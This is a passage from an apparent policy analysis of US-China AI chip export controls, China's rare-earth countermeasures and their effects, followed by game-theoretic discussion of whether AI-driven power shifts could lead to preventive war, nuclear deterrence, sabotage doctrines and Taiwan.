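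In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to its Entity List. Fortnam (2024) reports in *New controls to deter China's chip advancements include extraterritorial measures* that BIS also introduced two foreign direct product rules. The Biden administration's last large step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted all countries into tiers with different access to American chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

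Policy on sales to China then changed direction several times. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, whose rated performance is more than six times the H20's, and licensing began in January 2026. The chips passed through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff and get around the constitutional ban on taxing exports. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* says that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve the sales faster. Also in January, Congress was considering tighter limits on cloud access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded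 that allowing the sales while considering these limits sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted.

The largest gap in the controls was cloud computing. They covered shipping a chip to China, but not renting one in Malaysia to a Chinese company. BIS moved to close this gap in November 2026, days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had come under scrutiny for ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

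According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 H100s, each rated at about 15,800. Linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster into small ones. The rule also requires licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies there.

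This is the panopticon effect as well as the chokepoint effect, because data centres have to find out who their customers really are. Senators have proposed a bill that would go further by having the Commerce Department track individual chips.

### China's minerals and its refusal to buy

China imposed its own controls in step with the American ones. In August 2023, it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips and sensors. In December 2024, the day after the new American controls, it banned sales of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. In April 2025, during a tariff fight, it introduced licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. Shortages of rare-earth magnets soon interrupted car production, and Ford closed a plant in Chicago for a week.

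The largest clash began on 30 September 2025, when the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the Affiliates Rule, which extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its lists. China responded in October with controls on five more rare earths. It also claimed authority over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the US does over those made with American technology. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea, each side suspended its new measure for a year. In November 2026 both extended their suspensions to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

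China's control over minerals has helped to hold back American restrictions on chips. Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. But this leverage has limits, since Washington issued the remote-access rule a week after the two extensions.

Beijing has also discouraged purchases of the American chips that Washington was willing to sell. In the summer of 2025 its internet regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials urged companies to avoid it. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that exports of the H200, another of these chips, were so far "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let ByteDance and Tencent import some H200s under case-by-case licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach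 China under case-by-case import licenses*, says the United States allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $30,000 each, that is 80,000 chips, equal to half a percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025.

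### What is in force in December 2026

Several of the best-known measures are suspended, and the rest differ widely in scope. The dates for China's metal controls come from Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that a ban on selling the American military dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, stayed in force.

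| Measure | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US ban on selling the most advanced AI chips to China | In force |
| US licences for H200 sales to China | Granted since January, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory | In force |
| US remote-access rule | In force since 19 November; existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence |
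| US Affiliates Rule | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | Mostly rescinded, including its controls on model weights |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | In force since April 2025 |
| Chinese controls of October 2025, including those on foreign-made products | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
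| Chinese ban on dual-use exports to the US military | In force |

### The effect on Chinese compute

Measuring the effect of the controls requires guessing how many chips China would have bought without them. The simplest guess is that it would have kept its old share. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. In its latest quarter, licensed sales made up about 2 percent. On that assumption, American controls and Chinese refusals together removed about nine-tenths of direct sales. This probably overstates the loss, because American spending on AI has grown so fast that China's share would have shrunk anyway.

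It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Critics trace as much as 20 percent of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If they are right, the controls mostly moved the chips to South-East Asia. But their figure is an upper limit. Rented chips are also worth less to China than its own because Washington can cut off access to them, as it is now trying to do. Smuggling adds an unknown number of chips. CNAS's central estimate for 2024 was 140,000, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

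The investment bank Jefferies expects the remote-access rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, compared with a forecast of sales without the rule. Colette Kress, who is running Nvidia for now, expects other customers to make up the lost sales. The rule could limit Chinese companies' access to chips in either case, because they would not get the chips sold to other customers.

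### The effect on Chinese models

Epoch AI's record of the gap between American and Chinese models starts in 2023, after the first controls. Researchers therefore cannot compare the gap before and after the controls, and have to rely on indirect evidence.

One method estimates how long a shortage of compute delays a developer. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months, as methods improve. A developer with a quarter of the compute would have to wait for two halvings, or 16 months. In practice, this method greatly overstates the delay. It implies that Kimi K2 Thinking, which used perhaps a hundredth of Grok 4's computation, should have been released more than four years after Grok 4, but it was released four months after. Copying explains part of the difference, and xAI probably used some of its compute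 inefficiently.

Developers' own accounts are more direct. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips and going back to Nvidia's. That delay is relative to DeepSeek's own schedule, and *The Business Times*' sources made a similar comparison when they warned of slower releases at Moonshot. These people know their business, but they also have reasons to blame someone else for delays.

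None of this evidence shows what well-enforced controls would do. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which China cannot legally buy. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months, and have probably done more to limit how many customers they can serve. The remote-access rule is a better test. If chips matter as much as the rule's supporters believe, Chinese developers should fall further behind during 2027.

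### The effect on Chinese chipmaking

The controls have made Chinese AI chips worse but increased demand for them. Huawei designed its first large AI chip for TSMC's factories and would presumably still use them if Washington had not cut off its access in 2020. It now relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which cannot buy ASML's best machines, which print details as small as 13 nanometres in one exposure. SMIC's older machines can print details of about 38 nanometres, so for finer details it has to expose the same layer several times, and every exposure can go wrong. In a hypothetical chip with 20 critical layers and a 99 percent success rate for each exposure, 82 percent of chips would survive one exposure per layer, but only 55 percent would survive three.

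Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some outside estimates were several times higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled parts that TSMC made for it through an intermediary. Even the higher estimates were small compared with Nvidia's output, which was in the millions.

Chinese demand has shifted toward domestic chips since the export controls began. Before the controls, Chinese internet companies had little reason to buy these chips, which were slower than Nvidia's and had worse software. Huawei has since overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI compute in China. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

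Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency in chips long before the controls, having set up a national chip fund in 2014 and published targets in 2015. But subsidies had struggled to persuade private buyers to choose Chinese suppliers, and the controls quickly did so. Chinese chipmakers also rushed to buy the equipment that was still legal. Their purchases rose 35 percent in 2024 to nearly $50 billion, according to the industry association SEMI. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the kind of lithography machine that only ASML sells, with working chips perhaps five years away. That is later than Beijing hoped but much sooner than most Western experts had expected.

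### The effect on allies

American controls depend most on the Netherlands and Japan, because a ban on American equipment achieves little if Chinese factories can buy the Dutch or Japanese equivalent. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023. Washington rewarded them with exemptions from parts of the December 2024 rules, but did not exempt South Korea or Taiwan. One of the bills now before the Senate would compel allies to match American restrictions, which suggests that its sponsors don't expect persuasion to be enough.

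Compliance has hurt allies, though less than they feared at first. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, as Chinese chipmakers stocked up. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, was hit harder. It belonged to a Chinese group that the Affiliates Rule would have covered. The Dutch government took control of the company in the autumn of 2025, China blocked exports from its Chinese factories, and carmakers in Europe and Japan ran short of chips. Small countries in the supply chain now have to deal with demands from both the United States and China. A report for the Dutch government by China Kennisnetwerk (2026) describes how export controls have grown from a tool of arms control into a way for great powers to keep an economic advantage.

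The best estimate of the cost to American companies comes from a 2024 study led by Matteo Crosignani of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It found that export controls erased about $130 billion of the market value of American suppliers whose Chinese customers were targeted. The economists predicted each supplier's share price from its usual relationship with the market, and compared its later performance with that of suppliers without such customers. The affected suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the controls didn't cover, and there was no sign that they replaced them with customers or partners in friendlier countries.

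Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* draws on this study to predict that the controls will "cripple" American makers of chip equipment. But Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA all reported record revenue in 2025, because the AI boom raised demand elsewhere. They would probably have earned even more with unrestricted access to China.

### Buying time

Supporters of the controls care most about the next few years. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* calls access to compute a key determinant of how fast AI will progress. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued in January 2025 that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be unipolar for at least a while, and that the leader might turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. A chip shortage in 2027 could matter more than a surplus in 2035 if AI soon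 does most AI research.

Critics of chip export bans argue that they weaken the American position in the long run. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but the argument can be judged separately from that interest. According to critics, while Chinese developers build on American chips, American companies earn the money that pays for the next generation of chips, and Washington keeps a supply it can cut off in a crisis. They argue that a ban uses up that leverage and leads Chinese buyers to fund a competitor.

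The effect of export controls depends heavily on timing, as an invented example shows. Suppose that under free trade China would buy 10 units of compute a year and make 1, with domestic output growing 20 percent a year. Under controls it can buy only 2 units a year, but domestic output grows 60 percent a year because Chinese producers have a captive market. At first, China gets 3 units a year under controls instead of 11. After five years it would get about 12.5 units a year in either case, and from then on it gets more under controls. The controls therefore make sense to someone who thinks the decisive period falls within those five years, but not to someone who expects a slow contest over factories and exports.

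The weak point is that nobody knows the growth rates. If Chinese output grew at 40 percent under controls, the crossing would come after about seven years. The supporters' case has become stronger as AI progress has sped up. It was weaker for most of the past four years because policy was harsh enough to persuade Beijing to find substitutes but still kept Chinese developers supplied in the meantime.

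The H200 episode also weakens the critics' case for selling China more chips. Washington offered better chips than Huawei could make, and Beijing turned most of them away. Perhaps Beijing had concluded from earlier bans that American supplies were unreliable, in which case the critics were right in 2022. But its refusal means that selling more chips now is unlikely to make China dependent again.

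### What closing the system costs a hegemon

According to hegemonic stability theory, the leading state keeps the world economy open, but chip controls make it less open. Krasner's argument that know-how spreads through open borders helps explain why a leader would impose them. A leader that expects to lose its technological edge has a reason to limit how its know-how spreads.

A hegemon can deny its chief rival a technology and still maintain an open order among other countries. The order that theorists of hegemony admired was never open to everyone. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies ran CoCom, a committee that kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc, while trade among themselves grew faster than ever. Kindleberger thought the leader's main duties were to buy other countries' goods and to lend in a crisis, and a leader can do both while controlling exports.

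Restrictions are harder to sustain now than during the Cold War for two reasons. First, the Soviet Union traded little with the West, but China is the largest trading partner of most countries and controls hubs of its own, so it can retaliate against both the leader and its allies. Second, CoCom's members decided by consensus, whereas the United States alone decided on the foreign direct product rule and the November licences, with which other countries must comply. Singapore, for example, belongs to Pax Silica, yet its companies now need a licence to buy the chips.

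The US government announced the remote-access rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), where it also said it was committed to "the global adoption of American technology". It can probably restrict access and still promote adoption if the restrictions stay narrow and predictable. Farrell and Newman write of such networks that "focal points of cooperation have become sites of control", and each time a hub is used for control, its other users have a reason to look for a way round it. When the United States aims a restriction at China, it loses some sales and some leverage over China. If the restriction also affects Singapore, Brazil or the Netherlands, the United States also loses some of the trust that made those countries willing to depend on American technology.

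## Could a sudden shift in AI capability lead to war?

A sudden shift in AI capability could lead to war if a government expected to lose badly from the shift, believed an attack would prevent it, and thought it could survive the response. All three conditions will seldom hold between nuclear-armed states, so the risk is probably low. But war is hard to rule out, because the decision to attack would depend on what leaders believe about AI systems that do not exist yet.

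### When a bargain fails

War is expensive, so two states in a dispute should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail, and found two main answers that do not require anyone to be irrational.

One possible cause of war is private information. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Fearon explains that Japan knew more about both armies but could not prove its strength without revealing how it planned to win. AI could recreate this problem, because a government that has found a way into its rival's military networks cannot prove that it has access without helping the rival to block it.

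The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Suppose two states divide something worth 1 a year, such as control of a disputed region, and one of them is about to become weaker relative to the other. The model needs five quantities:

- *p* is the declining state's chance of winning a war now;
- *p*′ is its chance of winning from next year onwards;
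- *c* is what a war would cost the declining state, as a lasting loss per year;
- *r* is what a war would cost its rival, measured in the same way;
- *d* is the weight each state gives to next year compared with this year.

The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, so by fighting now the declining state can expect *p* − *c* a year. If it waits, the most its rival can give it this year is the entire prize. From next year the rival will accept no less than it could get by fighting, which is 1 − *p*′ − *r*, and that leaves the declining state with at most *p*′ + *r*. Averaged over time, waiting is worth (1 − *d*) + *d*(*p*′ + *r*). The declining state therefore fights if

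*d*(1 − *p*′) − (1 − *p*) > *c* + *dr*.

The left side is roughly the rise in the rival's chance of winning, and the right side is roughly what the two states save by not fighting. Powell (2006) showed that the same condition explains several kinds of conflict, including coups and civil wars. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than a peaceful deal is worth.

In the table, *d* is 0.95 and the declining state starts with a 60 percent chance of winning.

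| Chance of winning after the shift | Cost of war to each state | Left side | Right side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.265 | 0.293 | A bargain exists |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.455 | 0.293 | War |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.975 | A bargain exists |

In the second row, the declining state can get 0.45 a year by fighting. Its rival would be willing to promise it 0.5 a year, which would leave both better off. But next year the rival could take 0.75 a year by force, so it would break the promise, and both states know this. With costs of 0.5 each, no shift is large enough to cause a war. Even for a state certain to win this year and certain to lose next year, the left side would be only 0.95.

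The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. If the declining state's fall from 0.6 to 0.1 took seven years in equal steps, the rising state could give it the whole prize during those years, which would be worth slightly more to it than fighting. This is the most favourable case for peace, and few rising states would concede that much.

The model assumes that both states know the odds and the costs, that nobody can enforce a promise between them, and that a war settles the matter permanently. The last assumption is the least realistic for AI, because a country can rebuild a data centre. Powell's own version measures the cost of war by the share of the prize that fighting destroys. For very patient states, a war that destroys a third of the prize makes sense only if waiting would lower a state's chance of winning by more than 50 percentage points, and a war that destroys half or more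 never makes sense.

Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, call large and rapid economic shifts "exceedingly rare". In an earlier paper, introduced in Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, they argued that the dangerous shifts come mostly from weapons programmes, especially nuclear ones. AI could shift power in either way. If it adds to power mainly by raising output, rivals should have years to adjust, but a new means of attack that spreads as software could change the military balance much faster.

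### Who would attack whom?

RAND researchers have applied this reasoning to AGI in the most detail. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) uses a framework with four main variables, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 430*. The table shows how each variable might apply to AI.

| Variable | Raises the risk | Lowers the risk |
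|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | AI improves itself quickly, and the first state to have AGI keeps its advantage | AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, and rivals catch up |
| Effectiveness of an attack | AGI depends on a few exposed data centres | Data centres are dispersed, hardened and easy to replace |
| Cost of an attack | The attacker expects no serious retaliation | The target can retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons |
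| Belief that conflict is inevitable | Leaders expect war or extreme demands later | Leaders expect to live with a stronger rival |

In the worked example, the last variable can turn peace into war. When the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.3, it waits because it expects a peaceful settlement next year. If it expects a war next year anyway, waiting is worth only about 0.19 a year, compared with 0.45 for fighting now.

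Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They found an attack more likely when a state has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it than when a state wants to stop a rival from gaining one. Their revised paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

That reverses the usual worry about a desperate challenger, but it makes sense because a state with AGI would know what the technology could do, while a state trying to prevent it would have to start a war over a forecast. The monopolist might also be much stronger than its target. Two precedents are somewhat reassuring. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its atomic monopoly, and in 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities but decided against it,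 even though China had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

In the model, China is the declining state while the American lead is growing. But if the United States got AGI first and China was months from matching it, the United States would be the one facing a loss of relative power. A lead of less than a year would give the leader little time to benefit from its monopoly and the follower less reason to panic, provided the leader could not make its advantage permanent in that time.

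### What leaders believe

Leaders considering a preventive attack must predict a future threat, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq no longer had. With AI, the danger of such an attack is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and lasting, decisive military advantages. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, points out that explaining to leaders how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, but that keeping them uninformed also seems reckless.

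Chinese leaders do not currently appear to hold the dangerous beliefs. Mazarr writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as having the best model. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, adds in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that China might be content to let Americans reach AGI first and then copy it. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China hoped to steal. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

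They could also overestimate that control. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

RAND has given officials and experts fictional crises to test how they might react. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants discussed a scenario called "Two Moonshots" in a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage urged more aggressive responses.

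*Intelligence Rising*, an older game, usually has four teams, which play AI companies and the governments of countries such as China and the United States. Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024), drawing on the experience of people who had run 43 sessions, found that both races between players and disruptions to the chip supply were destabilising. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

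These results fit Burdette and Demelash's view that beliefs matter. However, they are poor evidence of how often governments would attack, because the organisers decide how powerful AI becomes and the players do not risk their lives by making a mistake.

### Could AI cancel nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear weapons make war so destructive that, in the model, no shift in power is worth fighting over, but this holds only if the weapons survive. Suppose that war would reduce the declining state's payoff by 0.5 a year, and that AI will soon let its rival win with certainty and without losses. The left side of the inequality is then 0.55 and the right side 0.5, so the declining state would rather fight now. It still would not choose a full nuclear war, in which it would lose more than the whole prize is worth, but it might gamble on a limited attack.

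To escape retaliation, a state would have to destroy nearly all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a single strike or stop nearly all of those launched in response. The former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner and others have suggested that superintelligence could make this possible. Fearon, writing about AGI in the 2025 volume, thinks this is very unlikely.

In a first strike, the attacker has to find submarines at sea, missile launchers that move by road, and bombers that may be in the air, and hit them at almost the same moment. AI could help combine data from satellites, underwater microphones and other sensors. But thousands of machines and people would still have to work as planned, and nobody can rehearse the operation on the real enemy. If the defender has 100 such weapons and the attacker destroys each with a probability of 99 percent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one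 survives. The attacker would need a probability of 99.9 percent to reduce that chance to about 10 percent.

Defenders would also respond. They could build decoys, move weapons at random, and disconnect their command systems from outside networks. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, respectively. Fearon credits this idea to Andrew Lim. Fearon also relies on work by Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, who argues that combining the sensor data may be too complex for any computer if the defender uses deception.

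Missile defence faces similar obstacles. To protect cities, a defender has to stop nearly every warhead, while an attacker can add decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. An attacker can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to travel very long distances. A state that feared losing its deterrent might even smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities.

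Even an enormous economic lead would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea's population is 7 percent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very dangerous. Fearon compares great-power conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and conflict with them to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the prize can outbid a stronger opponent.

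Mueller replies that a leader who fears a rival is close to being able to launch a disarming strike might attack first, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume and formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, shares this concern.

Countermeasures would also have to be ready before the threat is, and a navy takes years to build a submarine. China would be more exposed than Russia in the meantime, because it had only an estimated 600 warheads in early 2025, according to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute. Some countermeasures are also dangerous. Weapons hidden in foreign cities would be hard to guard, and the discovery of one could itself start a war.

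Fearon concedes part of this. He expects that threats to nuclear forces would cause costly arms races, and he worries about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first. According to his 1995 paper, if a state's chance of winning is *p<sub>f</sub>* when it attacks first and *p<sub>s</sub>* when it attacks second, no stable bargain exists once *p<sub>f</sub>* − *p<sub>s</sub>* exceeds the two states' combined costs of war. He doubted that this alone had caused many wars, since even in July 1914 leaders did not reason in that way. But a first-strike advantage too small to rule out every stable bargain still reduces the range of bargains that both sides will keep.

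Fearon argues convincingly that a rational leader would not calmly plan a disarming strike. His argument does less to rule out panic, because fear would set in before anyone knew whether the countermeasures had worked.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) proposed that the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under their idea, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), if one state tried to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project. Those rivals might start by secretly corrupting a training run and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every state would expect this, none would make the attempt. The three also hoped that MAIM would discourage reckless projects whose creators might lose control of the AI.

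IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three claims:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence;
- given that expectation, China will sabotage the American project to prevent it;
- the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

The argument holds only if all three are true. If each were 70 percent likely given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about one in three.

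Detection is a serious problem for the plan. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised early objections to it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In Mazarr's later summary, no clear threshold marks the moment to attack, and spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify starting a war. Each side also has a reason to act early on weak evidence, because if it waits for proof, its rival might already have superintelligence and be able to block the attack.

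It is also unclear how much an attack would achieve. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Some attacks can reach data centres, as Iran showed in March 2026 when it bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But destroying computers does not destroy the knowledge of how to train a model, and a growing industry replaces its losses quickly. If a country's stock of AI chips was doubling every year and an attack destroyed three-quarters of it, the stock would regain its old size in about ten months, provided that the chip factories kept to their schedule and the new chips had buildings and power. China would probably need longer, because it has fewer suppliers.

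Cyber sabotage might cause less escalation than bombing, but it is harder to use as a threat. To deter a rival, a state has to reveal how it could get into the rival's training systems, which lets the rival fix the weakness. Secret attacks are also hard to trace, so a victim might retaliate against the wrong country or mistake an ordinary software failure for an act of war.

Critics also dispute the comparison to mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither had to strike first. Under MAIM, peace depends on a readiness to strike first, and Mazarr fears "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

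AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that sabotage can be a proportionate response to a bid for total power. Few governments now regard building superintelligence as an act of aggression, but the essay argues that this will change as they understand the stakes, and notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This answers the objection about norms better than the one about detection, because wider agreement that superintelligence is intolerable would not help a government tell whether its rival was six months or three years away from it.

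States might sabotage one another whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium and that pre-emptive strikes make the situation less stable. When the model includes shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, cooperation to stop the technology from spreading becomes possible. The result depends on the payoffs Root assigns to each outcome, but it suggests that low-level sabotage is more likely than a deliberate large war.

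### Promises and shelters

The alternative is to reduce the fear. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could credibly promise never to use AI to threaten another country's survival. They see two main difficulties. An aggressive government would make the same promise and break it once it was strong enough, so the penalty for breaking it would have to exceed the enormous gains from domination. And even a sincere president cannot guarantee that the next one will keep the promise.

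Patell and Guest are more hopeful if the rival is unsure what will happen. To feel threatened, Beijing has to believe that AI can give one state decisive power, that the United States will get there, and that Washington would use this power to destroy or subjugate China. If Beijing gave each of these a 30 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it would see a 2.7 percent chance of the worst outcome. If American promises halved only the last figure, that chance would fall to about 1.4 percent, and the reduction might be enough to make an attack look unnecessary. Patell and Guest also consider practical measures, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for how American models behave, though Beijing would still need some way to check which model the Pentagon was using.

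Katzke (2025) is more optimistic about cooperation and describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the race is a trust dilemma, inspections could help a great deal, because the two governments would already want the same outcome.

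Mazarr would combine formal promises by rivals not to attack each other's AI projects with better intelligence gathering and much stronger protection for computers, power supplies and other infrastructure. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly want the United States to prepare to survive whatever AGI brings, rather than rely on winning the race or slowing it down. Dispersing and hardening data centres would make a preventive attack less useful, but a rival that expects to lose the ability to stop a project later has a reason to attack before the work is finished. Protection is therefore safest when both countries build it before either believes that AGI is close.

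### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for these dangers to combine, because China and the United States already have a reason to fight there. China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether it would defend the island. Nuclear weapons make an invasion of either great power extremely unlikely, but they protect a third party much less. In Fearon's nuclear auction, Beijing might accept more risk over Taiwan than Washington would.

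In one kind of commitment problem, which Powell takes from Fearon, states bargain over something that affects their future strength, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Taiwan fits this description because it makes most of the world's advanced chips. A war that stopped its factories would halt much of the growth in American computing power. Chinese companies would lose less, because American export controls already stop them from buying the best chips. The controls therefore protect the American lead but weaken one of Beijing's reasons to leave the factories alone.

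An attack would still be unlikely to give China a working chip industry, since the factories need foreign equipment, materials and engineers. China would also suffer heavily from the damage to world trade. A government that believed it was about to fall permanently behind might accept those losses, but one that expected to close the gap would have good reason to wait.

Better AI could help either side in the fighting. Fearon worries that it might help China find and destroy American aircraft, ships and bases early in a war, and he notes that Chinese missiles already threaten them. In the longer run he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance, and an invasion fleet would have to cross more than 100 kilometres of water. Cyberattacks might also make commanders on both sides less confident that a complicated operation would work. The most dangerous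 time would be the short period when China had new targeting systems and the defenders had not yet adapted.

A crisis could also begin by accident. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a 2025 wargame run by the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. In the game, an AI malfunction set off a confrontation over Taiwan. American ships began patrolling with the Taiwanese navy, and the fictional Chinese leadership received reports that President Trump was close to announcing a formal alliance. The players were soon on the brink of war. American congressional staff and China specialists played the Chinese officials, so the game is better evidence of what Washington fears than of how Beijing would act.

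The two governments could agree in advance how to report and investigate such a malfunction, because neither wants an accidental war. They would find it much harder to agree on what happens to Taiwan if one of them gains a large and lasting lead in AI. Washington could promise not to use its lead to support Taiwanese independence, and Beijing could promise not to use force, but each would have to trust the other's future leaders to keep the promise when they had much less to lose by breaking it.

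## Has the AI gap made the United States and China more hostile?

AI has given the United States and China more to quarrel about, but most of their hostility predates the widespread belief that AI would be decisive. In 2026 relations improved even as AI advanced faster than ever. American politicians talk about winning an AI race, while Chinese policy puts more weight on cheap, widespread use. Some leading Chinese companies also want to build superintelligence. Both governments acknowledge shared dangers, but so far they have agreed to little more than discussing them.

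### An older rivalry

If the AI gap drove the hostility, relations should have worsened mainly after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which convinced many politicians that AI mattered, and disputes unrelated to AI should have worsened too. If AI is only one part of an older rivalry, relations should have worsened mostly before then, and disputes over tariffs or Taiwan should intensify and ease for reasons other than AI.

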